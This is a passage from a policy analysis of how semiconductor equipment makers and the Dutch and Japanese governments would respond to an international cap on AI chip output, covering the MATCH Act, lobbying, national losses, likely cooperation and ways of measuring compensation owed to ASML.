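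Companies and allied governments objected, and within two weeks Baumgartner was offering a milder version, as Reuters describes in *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* (2026). The table also draws on Tom's Hardware and on the *MATCH Act* (2026) and its substitute (2026), both from the U.S. House of Representatives.

| Provision | First version | Milder version |
|---|---|---|
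| ASML's and Nikon's immersion DUV machines | No sales to anyone in China | Unchanged |
| Lam's and Tokyo Electron's cryogenic etching machines | No sales to anyone in China | Dropped |
| Other sales to named Chinese chipmakers | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei, at all their sites | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, at sites already closed to American tools |
| Servicing machines at restricted sites | Licence needed, normally refused | Licence needed, no presumption of refusal |
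| Time for officials to list the equipment | 60 days | 90 days |

Baumgartner dropped the ban that would have cost an American company the most and kept the one that falls mainly on ASML. Members of Congress have more reason to listen to Lam than to a Dutch company, though this doesn't prove favouritism, since Tokyo Electron also benefited. In the same month, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, was pressing the State Department for curbs on ASML's sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026).

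American equipment makers had mixed interests in the bill. They had complained for years that foreign rivals could sell and service equipment that they couldn't. The sponsors took up that complaint, and Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* presented the bill as a way to "level the global playing field". But the first version would also have restricted the American companies further. They wanted Congress to restrict their rivals without further reducing their own sales, and the milder version came closer to that.

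Micron had a simpler interest, because CXMT and YMTC are its Chinese rivals in memory. Among the bill's backers, Senator Jim Risch represents Idaho, where Micron has its headquarters, and Senator Chuck Schumer and Representative John Mannion represent New York, where it is building fabs. In *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Rep. Baumgartner's office, Mannion mentions American leadership in memory chips as a reason for the bill. None of this shows that Micron asked for the bill, but a chipmaker can gain from a law that hurts the companies it buys machines from.

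Opponents of the bill included China and the Dutch government, which called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). A former congressman argued in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that Congress was repeating its 1998 mistake of putting commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded to those rules by selling satellites without American parts.

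The MATCH Act survived all of this. On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval its supporters needed to include it in the final annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still has to pass the defence bill and the president has to sign it, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century, so the MATCH Act will probably become law. The December text still lets companies service restricted machines if they get American permission.

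Nvidia's experience shows how much the success of lobbying depends on the White House. In 2025 Nvidia campaigned against the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for its chips. The White House took Nvidia's side, and negotiators removed the measure from that year's defence bill. Senator Jim Banks, who had proposed it, later accused Nvidia of spending $5 million to fight it. In 2026 Banks's next bill, which would block sales of Nvidia's better chips to China, made it into the final defence bill along with the MATCH Act. Nvidia still had plenty of money, but by late 2026 it had much less goodwill in Washington.

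### Why the AI boom makes this a mild test

ASML could probably replace many of the Chinese sales that the MATCH Act would stop. *ASML Aktie im Zangengriff der Politik*, a German stock analysis, reports that Bernstein estimates a full ban on immersion DUV sales to China would put 16 percent of ASML's revenue at risk, while JPMorgan expects an effect of about 10 percent. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) gives a figure of up to $9 billion. But ASML already expects more demand than it can meet, so it could offer some of the freed production slots to other customers, according to *ASML Aktie*, another German analysis.

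By a rough calculation, the boom could absorb about two-thirds of what ASML would lose in Chinese orders. Those orders are worth €7.1 billion, which is 16 percent of ASML's 2026 revenue and about 22 percent of its machine sales. If demand is 15 percent above supply, as assumed earlier, losing them reduces demand from 115 percent of supply to 93 percent, so machine sales fall by 7 percent instead of 22. This assumes that other customers want the same kind of machine, which is only partly true, because ASML's longest queues are probably for EUV.

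The same excess demand would offset only about a third of the loss from a freeze, and much of that demand might disappear once chipmakers learned that they couldn't expand. ASML may therefore have fought the MATCH Act less hard than it would have in a normal year, and it wouldn't have that reason to hold back if governments proposed a ceiling.

### Which objections a global ceiling would answer

A ceiling that applied to every country would answer the complaint about unequal rules. Applied and Lam would lose a good argument, because they could no longer say that Tokyo Electron was taking customers that American law had forced them to give up. But the American companies' behaviour over the MATCH Act suggests that they care about fairness mainly because they lose market share under unfair rules. They would still lose sales under an equal ceiling, so equal treatment wouldn't give them a reason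 to support one.

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, argues that restrictions push China to develop its own machines faster. ChinaTalk gives some support for this. ASML and Tokyo Electron mostly hire local engineers in China, and if the companies left, Chinese fabs could hire the same people to keep the machines running. Beijing RSLaser might be able to supply replacements for some of the light sources in lithography machines. Chinese etching and deposition tools are already close to what advanced chips require, but China is not known to use any comparable lithography machines in volume production. Applied, Lam and Tokyo Electron therefore have more to fear from Chinese competition than ASML does.

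A ceiling that applied to China would change this argument but not remove it. Chinese toolmakers would also lose AI orders, and MIRI's draft would restrict their research as well as ASML's. But China would still want its own machines for making phone and car chips, especially if the United States could veto each purchase of foreign equipment for AI chips. If the treaty replaced some existing export controls, China would have less reason to develop substitutes, and ASML might regain some customers. If the controls stayed in place, Fouquet could still make the same argument.

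The companies would have other objections even to a global cap, starting with the growth they would lose. Executives would probably say less about their profits than about jobs, national security and the danger that another country would cheat. The cap would need inspections good enough to address the fear of cheating, because even politicians who care little about ASML's income would worry about it.

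### Who would take which side

The companies would need allies, and the division between winners and losers would cut across the chip industry.

| Group | What a freeze would do to it | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC and memory companies | Raise prices but stop expansion | Opposed at first, then willing to bargain over quotas |
| Nvidia and other designers | Raise prices but limit units sold | Opposed |
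| Cloud companies | Limit new chips but make existing ones more valuable | Opposed, especially those with fewer chips |
| Phone and PC makers | Free memory and factory capacity for them | Mildly in favour, perhaps silently |
| Wafer and chemical suppliers | Leave sales steady but stop AI growth | Mildly opposed |
| Unions at equipment makers | Reduce hiring and possibly jobs | Opposed |
| Diversified shareholders | Lower some shares and perhaps raise others | Divided |
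| US states with equipment plants | Reduce jobs and tax income | Opposed |

The chip manufacturers' position matters most, because equipment makers would find it hard to defeat a cap without their customers' support. TSMC and SK Hynix could earn more under a cap, but they wouldn't necessarily welcome one. In July 2026 an industry group that includes SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron urged the White House not to intervene in the memory market during the shortage (Morales, 2026, *SK hynix, Samsung, Micron among semiconductor industry group lobbying against government intervention*; Deutscher, 2026, *Chipmakers urge White House to avoid broad memory market interventions*). Those companies were already charging very high prices and wanted to keep them. They would probably fear that a government that limited their output would limit their prices next, or would auction the quotas and keep the extra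 profit. A promise of free quotas might win some of them over, at the taxpayer's expense.

Cloud companies would mostly side with equipment makers, since they want more chips than they can get. But they sometimes support restrictions that favour them. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Microsoft and Amazon backed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given them priority over Chinese buyers. Under a cap, a cloud company with a large stock of chips could charge customers more to use them and would face fewer new competitors. The largest cloud companies might therefore care more about how governments allocated new chips than about how many could be made.

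Unions would probably strengthen the companies' case against a cap in the Netherlands and Germany, where they have influence at ASML, Zeiss and Trumpf. They have less influence at the American equipment makers, where most workers aren't unionized. Unions in other industries might support a cap if they thought AI threatened their members' jobs, so union federations could be divided.

ASML's shares fell by about 6 percent in one day in late November, when worries about the MATCH Act coincided with a wider sell-off in equipment shares. But many of ASML's shareholders are funds that also own TSMC and Nvidia. Such a fund might lose on ASML but gain on TSMC, so it would have less reason than ASML's managers to pay for a campaign.

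Applied has large operations in California and Texas, Lam in California and Oregon, and KLA in California and Michigan. ASML has plants in Connecticut and California. Senators from these states, and from states waiting for new fabs, would hear about any job losses. Schumer co-sponsored the MATCH Act, which could help Micron by holding back its Chinese rivals, but a freeze might stop Micron from finishing its New York fabs. Support in Congress for restricting equipment sales to China is therefore poor evidence of support for an output ceiling.

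### Signs of harder or softer opposition

The first useful evidence would come after an official proposal for a cap. American lobbyists must file quarterly reports, and if Applied, Lam or KLA mentioned chip production limits in theirs, it would show that they took the proposal seriously. A doubling of Applied's annual lobbying spending would be stronger evidence if the company had no large tax or tariff dispute at the time. A joint statement by SEMI against a cap would be a worse sign for the cap's supporters than statements from ASML or Lam, because it would suggest that the memory companies expected to lose too.

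New investment would also make the companies fight harder. If ASML approves the expansion it is considering for 2028, it will have more factory space to lose. The MATCH Act could have a similar effect by making ASML more dependent on AI. If ASML lost all its Chinese sales, about €9 billion a year, and didn't replace them, the AI machine share of its total sales in the middle case would rise from 31 to about 39 percent. Its results in late January 2027 should indicate roughly how much Chinese business it still expects.

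Opposition would be softening if companies stopped arguing about whether to have a cap and began arguing about its details. An equipment maker that asked for a slower start, permission to keep selling upgrades, or payment for cancelled machines would be telling governments what terms it might accept. It would be a stronger sign if a chipmaker such as TSMC asked which year's production would determine its quota, because equipment makers would then be losing the support of their largest customers.

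A fall in AI demand would be harder to interpret. If chipmakers had already stopped expanding, a freeze on output would cost equipment makers much less, so they would probably oppose it less. But they would also have idle factories, and might ask for government money even if no one had proposed a cap.

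## Predicting what the Dutch and Japanese governments would do

The Dutch and Japanese governments would probably protest and bargain hard, but then accept a ceiling that the United States and China had already agreed on. If Washington asked them to accept one that didn't bind China, they would probably refuse or comply only in part. The Netherlands has more to lose for its size, because ASML is a large company in a small economy. Japan has more ways to obstruct a ceiling, because it supplies materials that fabs use up every day and is paying for its own advanced chip factory.

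### What the Netherlands would lose

In the middle case, a freeze would cost ASML €10.3 billion in machine sales a year, about 0.9 percent of Dutch GDP. The Netherlands would lose less than that, because much of a machine's price pays for German optics and for light sources that ASML builds in San Diego. If half the value stays in the Netherlands, the loss is about 0.4 percent of GDP, or roughly a third of a normal year's growth.

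ASML's machines make up about 5 percent of Dutch goods exports, or nearly a tenth excluding goods that only pass through Dutch ports and warehouses. A freeze would remove slightly less than a third of those sales. ASML pays roughly 17 percent of its profit in income tax, mostly in the Netherlands. If its profit fell by €5.8 billion, the Dutch treasury could lose nearly €1 billion a year, about 2 percent of its corporate tax revenue.

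ASML employs a little over half of its 44,000 people in the Netherlands. If it cut 16 percent of its staff everywhere, the pessimistic estimate given earlier, about 3,700 Dutch jobs would go. That is a small loss for a country with about 10 million workers, but the Eindhoven region has only about 800,000 inhabitants, and VDL and many smaller suppliers would be cutting jobs there in the same year.

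Falling share prices would probably make the damage look worse than it was. ASML is Europe's most valuable company (The Star, *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs*, 2026). The main Amsterdam index limits any company to 15 percent of the total at its regular reviews, and ASML would otherwise make up far more. Dutch pension funds invest most of their money abroad, so pensioners would lose much less than the fall in the index would suggest.

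### How The Hague has responded to pressure

The Dutch government has usually given Washington most of what it wanted on sales to China, but several months late and in a weaker form. It stopped licensing exports of EUV machines to China in 2019. In late January 2023, it and Japan made a deal with the Biden administration to support the American controls of October 2022. According to CSIS, the two allies agreed to keep advanced lithography machines out of China and to stop their companies from taking over the sales that American toolmakers had given up. All three governments kept the terms quiet, probably to give China less reason to retaliate, and some officials would call the deal only an "understanding".

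American officials made it easier for the Dutch to agree. They restricted American companies first, to show that they weren't asking allies to bear a cost that Americans would not. They also kept stressing China's nuclear weapons and missiles. CSIS points out that EU law lets a member state control unlisted goods because of such weapons without a vote in Brussels or in the Dutch parliament, which helped a cabinet with a thin majority.

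From September 2023, ASML needed a Dutch licence to export its better immersion DUV machines. The Dutch government granted some licences, then partly revoked one at the start of 2024, reportedly after American officials had asked ASML to hold back shipments. In September 2024, the Dutch government extended the requirement to two older models. American rules already covered both, so the change cost ASML almost nothing, but it gave the Dutch government, rather than the American one, the decision on each sale. Dutch ministers evidently care who issues the licences as well as how many machines ASML sells.

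In 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch maker of simple chips. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* attributes the decision partly to American pressure. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, carmakers ran short of parts, and Honda factories in Mexico shut down. The Dutch government suspended its order against Nexperia within two months. Ministers would remember this episode if Washington asked them to join another measure that China opposed.

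ASML has put pressure on the government too. In early 2024 its chief executive, Peter Wennink, complained about plans to admit fewer skilled migrants and foreign students, and warned that ASML would grow elsewhere if it couldn't grow in the Netherlands. That March the government announced Project Beethoven, a €2.5 billion package for housing, transport, the power grid and technical education around Eindhoven. A month later ASML and the city signed a plan for a site with room for 20,000 more workers.

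Project Beethoven shows how quickly a Dutch cabinet will pay to keep ASML's growth in the Netherlands. ASML's threat to expand abroad would be much weaker under a worldwide cap, because it couldn't escape the cap by growing in France or the United States. It could still threaten to cut Dutch jobs before foreign ones. The government would also have its own reason to oppose a cap, because it would have paid for houses and railway works for employees who might never arrive.

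By May 2025 the Dutch cabinet was treating chips partly as a defence matter. Its letter to parliament on semiconductors, *Brief van de ministers van Economische Zaken* (2025), came from the defence ministers as well as those for the economy, education and trade. That might help supporters of a cap a little, because a defence ministry has less reason than an economics ministry to worry about ASML's orders and may take the dangers of uncontrolled AI more seriously.

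The Dutch have fought the MATCH Act harder than any earlier request. On 12 May 2026 the foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands had lodged objections with both Congress and the administration. In his written answers, *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21) aan de Ministers van Buitenlandse Handel* (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, 2026), he objected mainly to the United States applying its own law to Dutch exports, and secondarily to lost sales. He, the prime minister and the foreign minister had already made the same case while accompanying the Dutch king and queen on a visit to the United States.

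In June Sjoerdsma went to Washington to see the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and members of Congress. He told Bloomberg that it was "exceptional" for him to take such concerns to Congress. On the same trip he signed the Netherlands up to Pax Silica, an American-led coalition of countries that want their chip and AI supply chains to depend less on China. The Netherlands had been a "non-signing partner" since the coalition began in December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win*. Joining committed the Dutch to little, because the founding members' signatures were non-binding, and it left their export decisions alone.

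In September, Prime Minister Rob Jetten was still confident of reaching a compromise with Donald Trump (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten*, 2026). By mid-November, his government had formally rejected the US MATCH Act (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). Later that month, Jetten called the bill disproportionate and unacceptable. He said ASML was one of the few technologies for which both the Americans and the Chinese depend on Europe, and that the Netherlands had to guard that position with all its strength (ANP, *Jetten wil ASML bespreken met Trump op G20 in Miami*).

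Jetten plans to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. His cabinet wants Congress to remove the bill from the annual defence package, because it sees no chance that Congress will reject the whole package. The bill's supporters secured its place in the package on 3 December, so Jetten's best remaining hope is probably lenient enforcement. Getting it would give the Dutch good reason to appeal to the president first if he ever proposed a cap on AI chip output.

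### What the Dutch could withhold, and what they might accept

Supporters of a ceiling want Dutch help because ASML has a monopoly on EUV machines. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a halt to AI chip production is feasible because there are so few fabs, packaging plants, memory makers and EUV suppliers. They propose that governments refuse by default any company's request to send chipmaking equipment outside the agreement. But they assess only technical feasibility, not the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems that would worry the Dutch.

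The Dutch have less leverage than ASML's monopoly suggests. If the United States, China, Taiwan and South Korea all capped AI chip output, most of ASML's AI customers would stop ordering machines regardless of what the Dutch government did. A Dutch refusal to join would help only a country that stayed outside the agreement, wanted to build AI fabs and could do so without American machines, and it is hard to name such a country.

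The Dutch have a stronger bargaining position because ASML's engineers and spare parts keep existing EUV machines running. If the Dutch government could withdraw them, it could probably slow a fab that was breaking the cap within weeks. The other parties would want a guarantee of Dutch help before relying on it, and the Netherlands could charge for that guarantee.

Sjoerdsma has told parliament that Dutch and European controls are country-neutral, that officials judge each application on its merits, and that an export control is not an export ban. A cap that applied to every country would be closer to neutral than the MATCH Act is, but a flat ban on equipping AI fabs would conflict with case-by-case review and with the distinction between a control and a ban. His answers suggest the government might accept a system in which it issued the licences itself, within totals agreed with other countries,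 and in which ASML could keep selling service and upgrades.

The Dutch government would also want a vote on equipment sales. MIRI's draft treaty would let the United States and China jointly decide whether to allow each sale, which the Dutch would like less than the MATCH Act. They would want money too, perhaps through a second Project Beethoven for the Eindhoven region, although the coal ban shows that Dutch governments don't always compensate companies whose business they end.

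The EU would probably strengthen Dutch resistance to an American demand. At a meeting of EU ministers in Brussels in late 2026, the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, and several governments backed Sjoerdsma, according to Mediafax's *O lege americană privind exporturile către China provoacă tensiuni cu UE*. They also discussed a common response in case the MATCH Act passed. Šefčovič said allies should agree on controls together rather than have them imposed. A cap negotiated with the Europeans could meet that condition.

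The EU also has a blocking statute, which can forbid European companies to obey certain foreign laws, and an anti-coercion instrument, which allows trade retaliation. Sjoerdsma told parliament in June (*Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma*, 2026) that European law offers several ways to soften the effect of foreign rules, but would not say whether the cabinet would use any. He had reason to be careful, because if Brussels forbade ASML to obey an American rule, ASML would have to break one law or the other. China has a similar decree. It plans to use the decree to list foreign organizations that help enforce such rules, and it can also take countermeasures.

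Germany's interest is mainly industrial, because a freeze would hurt Zeiss and Trumpf. The German government can't veto ASML's exports, but it has a large vote in the EU and would expect a share of any compensation. German carmakers might push it to support a ceiling, since they buy memory chips and a ceiling would probably make those cheaper.

### What Japan would lose

| | Netherlands | Japan |
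|---|---|---|
| Yearly loss of the largest equipment maker, middle case | €10.3bn | ¥0.7tn |
| That loss compared with GDP | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Chip machines as a share of goods exports | About 5% | About 4% |
| Materials sales exposed to a deep cut | Small | Large |
| Advanced chip factories on its own soil | None | Micron's memory plant, Rapidus from 2027 |
| Public money in chip companies | Little | Trillions of yen |

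Japan's economy is more than three times as large as the Dutch one and depends less on any single chip company. Even if Screen, Kokusai Electric, Advantest and the other Japanese toolmakers together lost as much as Tokyo Electron, Japan's total loss would be only about 0.2 percent of GDP. Japan's materials companies would lose much more from a deep cut in output than from a freeze, so the Japanese government, unlike the Dutch, would care a lot about how low the cap is set.

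The stock market would also magnify the loss in Japan. The Nikkei 225, the index that Japanese newspapers quote most, gives more weight to companies with a high price per share. Tokyo Electron and Advantest together have often made up more than a tenth of it. The Japanese government has spent years encouraging households to buy shares, so it would dislike headlines about a falling index.

Japan's most awkward problem would be Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 to make two-nanometre chips in Hokkaido. Rapidus hopes to start volume production in 2027, and AI companies are among the customers it wants most. The government had committed about ¥1.7 trillion to it by early 2026 and planned to raise the total to nearly ¥3 trillion. If a treaty based quotas on past production, Rapidus would get nothing, because it has none. Unless it could fill the plant with other chips, taxpayers could lose more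 on Rapidus than Tokyo Electron would lose in sales over two years.

The Japanese state has also invested in chip materials. In 2024 a government-backed fund bought JSR, the photoresist maker, for about ¥900 billion. The fund expected JSR to grow and planned to sell it later, so even flat sales would hurt the investment.

### Japan's quieter record

Japan followed the January 2023 deal with a broader rule than the Dutch one. From July 2023 exporters needed a licence for 23 types of chip equipment, including tools for cleaning, deposition, lithography and etching. The rule gave easier treatment to exports to 42 countries and regions, which did not include China, though it didn't mention China by name. Japanese toolmakers then sold more to China than before, as ASML did.

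Japanese officials also seem to have talked Washington out of a restriction. In December 2024 the United States added about 140 companies, most of them Chinese, to its trade blacklist but left out CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, which earlier plans had reportedly included. Press accounts citing unnamed officials attributed the omission partly to Japanese opposition, since Japanese toolmakers sold to CXMT. These accounts are plausible because Toyota had reportedly told the Japanese government earlier that year that it feared China would respond to new chip controls by cutting off minerals that carmakers need.

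Japan has said much less about the MATCH Act than the Netherlands has. Press coverage of the bill often mentions Dutch ministers but hardly mentions Japanese ones. Yet Tokyo Electron gets a larger share of its revenue from China than ASML does. ASML's share was 19 percent in the first nine months of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. Japanese officials may be objecting in private, as they apparently did over CXMT. They also had less to object to after the bill's sponsors dropped the ban on selling cryogenic etching machines.

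China has been pressuring Japan in a wider dispute that began over Taiwan in late 2025. In June 2026 it placed 20 Japanese organizations on its export control list and another 20 on a watchlist (Hsiao, 2026, *China adds 40 Japanese entities to export control and watch lists*). In September it imposed what it called a provisional anti-dumping measure, which requires importers of Japanese dichlorosilane, a chemical used to make chips, to pay deposits of up to 99.2 percent. The measure affected Shin-Etsu and other exporters, and Japan protested (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026, *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports*).

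This dispute makes Japan more dependent on American protection, so Japan seems less likely than the Netherlands to openly refuse an American request. Japan was also among the first countries to sign Pax Silica. Judging by its record, it would probably agree in public and try to get the details changed in private.

### What Japan could withhold, and what it might accept

Japanese suppliers could stop a working fab sooner than a ban on new Dutch machines could affect it, because the fab uses up the suppliers' products. The delays in this table are rough guesses based on the stocks chipmakers usually keep.

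| What a government withholds | Country | What stops | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New EUV machines | Netherlands | New production lines | A year or more |
| Service and parts for EUV machines | Netherlands | Existing lines, gradually | Weeks to months |
| Photoresists | Japan | Existing lines | One to several months |
| Blanks for EUV masks | Japan | New chip designs | A few months |
| Glass cloth and insulating film | Japan | Packaging of AI chips | A few months |

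The materials in the last row are especially useful for a cap on AI chips. Resists and wafers are used to make every kind of chip, so withholding them would also hurt phone and car makers. T-glass and Ajinomoto's film have other uses too, but the largest and hottest packages need the most of them. Inspectors could compare the amount of film and glass cloth delivered to a packaging plant with the number of AI chips it reported.

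Japan has once restricted exports of chipmaking materials to put pressure on another country, with mixed results. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, it tightened export licensing on photoresists and two other chipmaking chemicals sold to South Korea. Samsung and SK Hynix were alarmed, but they drew on their stocks, found some supplies elsewhere and kept producing. South Korea then paid its own companies to make substitutes, and some Japanese chemical companies permanently lost business. Japan lifted the restrictions in March 2023. Threatening to withhold materials can therefore help a government gain a say in negotiations, but carrying out the threat loses sales and gives customers a reason to find other suppliers.

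Japan's main demand would probably be a quota for Rapidus. Granting one might add little to total AI chip output, because even a successful Rapidus would be tiny compared with TSMC for years. But other countries with new fabs would ask for the same, and many such exceptions would raise the cap. Japan would also want a vote alongside the United States and China, and freedom for Tokyo Electron to supply fabs that make non-AI chips. The Japanese government already spends heavily on chip companies, so its ministers would probably find it easier than Dutch ones to justify paying compensation.

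### American power over foreign machines

If either government refused to restrict exports, the United States could try to do so itself. Under its foreign direct product rule, it claims control over goods made abroad with American technology, and related rules cover foreign goods that contain American parts. If the Commerce Department applied these rules to EUV machines for AI fabs, ASML would need an American licence to send one from the Netherlands to Taiwan. If ASML shipped the machine without one, the department could fine it or forbid American companies to supply it, and ASML can't build an EUV machine without the light source from San Diego.

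The threat has had an effect before. In July 2024, news reports that the Biden administration was considering such a rule helped push ASML's shares down by more than 10 percent in a day. The administration widened the rule that December but exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had adopted their own controls. The MATCH Act would put such exemptions at risk by setting a deadline for allies.

This power has limits. Intel, Micron and TSMC's Arizona plants all need ASML's machines and engineers, so the United States could block a particular sale much more easily than it could cut ASML off altogether. It also has less power over Japanese materials, because photoresist probably depends much less on American technology than an etching machine does.

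But Washington might not need to threaten ASML, because TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix depend on machines from Applied, Lam and KLA, and on American chip design software. The United States could tell them directly to stay below a ceiling or lose American parts and service. It could probably hold down output in Taiwan and South Korea for several years without Dutch or Japanese help. It would need that help mainly to stop China from expanding, to catch cheating, and to keep the ceiling in place if a later American president lost interest.

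### Where the record on China misleads

Neither government has ever agreed to a restriction that cost its companies as much as a freeze would. The Dutch cooperated in 2023, but ASML's sales to China were booming at the time, so the Dutch are probably less willing to accept losses than their cooperation suggests.

China's opposition to export controls, by contrast, makes the record understate how willing the Dutch and Japanese governments would be to cooperate with a cap that China had signed. Under export controls, a government that helps the United States risks retaliation from China, and its companies risk losing the Chinese market to local rivals. Bernstein, a broker, estimates that Chinese toolmakers' share of sales in China has grown from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to Hindustan Times. If China had signed the agreement, Dutch ministers would worry less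 about those rivals, and China might punish the Netherlands for refusing to cooperate.

In 2023, both governments used regulations to control chip equipment beyond the list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinates export controls. The Dutch could probably restrict sales to AI fabs the same way, because EU law lets member states control unlisted goods for reasons of public security. CSIS disagrees, arguing in 2026 that neither government can control equipment beyond the Wassenaar list. A treaty with binding production limits would be harder to adopt, because both parliaments would normally have to approve it. Jetten's Dutch coalition took office in February 2026 without a majority and would need opposition votes.

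The record also contains very little evidence of how either government judges the danger from AI. The controls on China were meant to keep useful technology from a military rival. Supporters of a cap would be asking ministers to accept that AI could endanger everyone, including their own citizens. After a serious AI accident, the Dutch cabinet might want a cap for its own reasons, and its years of argument with Washington over DUV machines would then be a poor guide to what it would do.

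### Three ways a ceiling could reach the allies

In this table, a government cooperates if, within 18 months of a request or an agreement, it stops its companies from equipping AI fabs beyond the ceiling. The percentages are judgements, and someone who knew the two cabinets well could reasonably put any of them 15 points higher or lower.

| How the ceiling arrives | Netherlands cooperates | Japan cooperates |
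|---|---|---|
| The United States and China agree, then present it to allies | 75% | 70% |
| All four negotiate from the start and reach agreement | 90% | 90% |
| The United States asks without China | 25% | 40% |

If the United States and China presented them with a finished agreement, both allies would be angry about how they had been treated. Japan still remembers July 1971, when Richard Nixon announced that he would visit China and gave Tokyo almost no warning. But refusing would gain them very little, since the two largest powers would be enforcing the cap and most of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's AI customers would have stopped expanding. They would probably spend the 18 months bargaining over money, votes and service. Japan gets the lower figure because it has its own fabs and could go on equipping Rapidus, while the Netherlands would have nobody to sell to.

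Joint negotiation would produce the most reliable cooperation, but the talks would be more likely to fail or to end in a weaker ceiling, because each government would make requests on behalf of its companies. If the Dutch and Japanese turned a freeze into a ceiling that rose by 10 percent a year, ASML's first-year loss would fall by about a third, and the world would make more AI chips. The talks would also take longer, which would give chipmakers more time to stock up. Supporters who think the danger is close might prefer to reach an agreement with China first and pay the allies afterwards.

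If the United States made the request without China, it would presumably keep its limits on sales to China as well, so ASML could lose up to €7.1 billion of Chinese sales on top of the €10.3 billion, or 39 percent of its 2026 revenue. Chinese chipmakers would be free to expand with whatever machines they could get. The Dutch government would almost certainly call this unacceptable, with EU support, and might try to wait for the next American election.

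Japan would be more likely to agree and then ask for exceptions, starting with Rapidus. Even if the Dutch and Japanese governments both refused to cooperate, the United States could still limit output at TSMC and SK Hynix by threatening to cut off their supply of American tools, so equipment makers could still lose most of their AI orders.

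## Working out how much compensation is owed and who could pay it

A government that wanted to compensate ASML for a freeze could put the loss at €1 billion or at €470 billion, depending on what it counted. Courts would probably award the company little or nothing. The extra profit on AI chips created by a cap might cover a payment based on lost profit, but most of it would be earned in the United States, Taiwan and South Korea, and none in the Netherlands.

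### What counts as the loss

Under a freeze, an equipment maker's customers would cancel orders, its assembly halls would stand idle, its profit and share price would fall, and some of its workers would lose their jobs. These losses overlap, because cancelled orders reduce profit and lower profit reduces the share price. A government would have to choose one measure of the company's loss, or it would pay for the same loss twice.

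The measures differ so much mainly because of growth. Investors value a company by adding up its future profits and discounting them, which means counting a euro next year as worth less than a euro today. If profit grows at a steady rate forever:

value = yearly profit ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

This illustration uses a company with a profit of 10 a year and a discount rate of 9 percent.

| What investors expect | Value of the company |
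|---|---|
| Profit of 10, growing 5 percent a year | 250 |
| Profit of 10, staying flat | 111 |
| Profit halves to 5 and stays there | 56 |

The owners lose 139 if the growth ends, even though the company still earns 10 a year. They lose only another 55 if the profit also halves.

ASML is an extreme case because investors expect so much growth. It earned €10.6 billion after tax in the first nine months of 2026, according to Infobae. Without the gain on its Mistral stake, and with a fourth quarter in line with its forecast, its profit for the year would be about €15.5 billion. RTTNews' *ASML Q3 Profit Surges, Lifts FY26 Outlook; Warns About Supply Constraints* (2026) gives a share price of €1,538 on 14 October and quarterly earnings of €12.93 a share. These figures imply about 384 million shares and a market value of €590 billion. At a 9 percent discount rate, that price makes sense only if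 profit grows by more than 6 percent a year forever, or much faster for a while and then more slowly.

In the middle case, a freeze would cost ASML €5.8 billion of operating profit a year, or about €4.8 billion after tax. If profit fell by that much and never grew again, the company would be worth €119 billion, a loss of about €470 billion. Only €53 billion of that loss would come from profit ASML earns today, and the rest would come from the growth it was expected to have.

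| What counts as the loss | Assumption | ASML's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 7,000 jobs at €150,000 each | €1bn |
| Idle plant | A third of roughly €7bn of buildings and equipment | €2bn |
| Cancelled orders | Two years of machines for AI growth, at a 56% gross margin | €12bn |
| Profit lost for ten years, compared with 2026 | €4.8bn a year after tax | €31bn |
| Profit lost permanently, compared with 2026 | €4.8bn a year after tax | €53bn |
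| Profit lost permanently, compared with plans for 2028 | €9bn to €15bn a year after tax | €100bn to €170bn |
| Share value | Profit falls by €4.8bn and stops growing | €470bn |

The choice of measure affects the estimated loss more than the uncertainty about how many of ASML's machines make AI chips. The permanent loss compared with 2026 is €28 billion in the low case for AI's share and growth, and €83 billion in the high case. A two-year backlog would reduce the middle estimate from €53 billion to about €45 billion, because the losses would start later.

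The figure of €470 billion is probably too high even for the fall in the value of ASML's shares, since the company could still sell better machines and more service. If its reduced profit grew by 4 percent a year, the loss would be about €375 billion. A government that paid anything like this would also be insuring shareholders against the end of the AI boom, which could cut the share price without any treaty. The most defensible measure seems to be how far ASML's annual profit falls below its level in the year before talks began, for as long as the treaty lasts. ASML would call this unfair because it ignores growth the company might otherwise have had.

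ASML wouldn't need compensation to survive. Hargreaves Lansdown's *ASML (Q3 Results)* (2026) reports that it had €10.8 billion of net cash and bought back €4.1 billion of its own shares in the third quarter. Free cash flow was €11.4 billion, more than twice net income, and customers' advance payments probably explain much of the difference. If a treaty banned delivery of the machines, those customers would want their money back, and ASML would have much less cash to spare. A small parts maker with a bank loan would be in trouble sooner, so the most urgent payments would also be among the smallest.

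### What European courts would award

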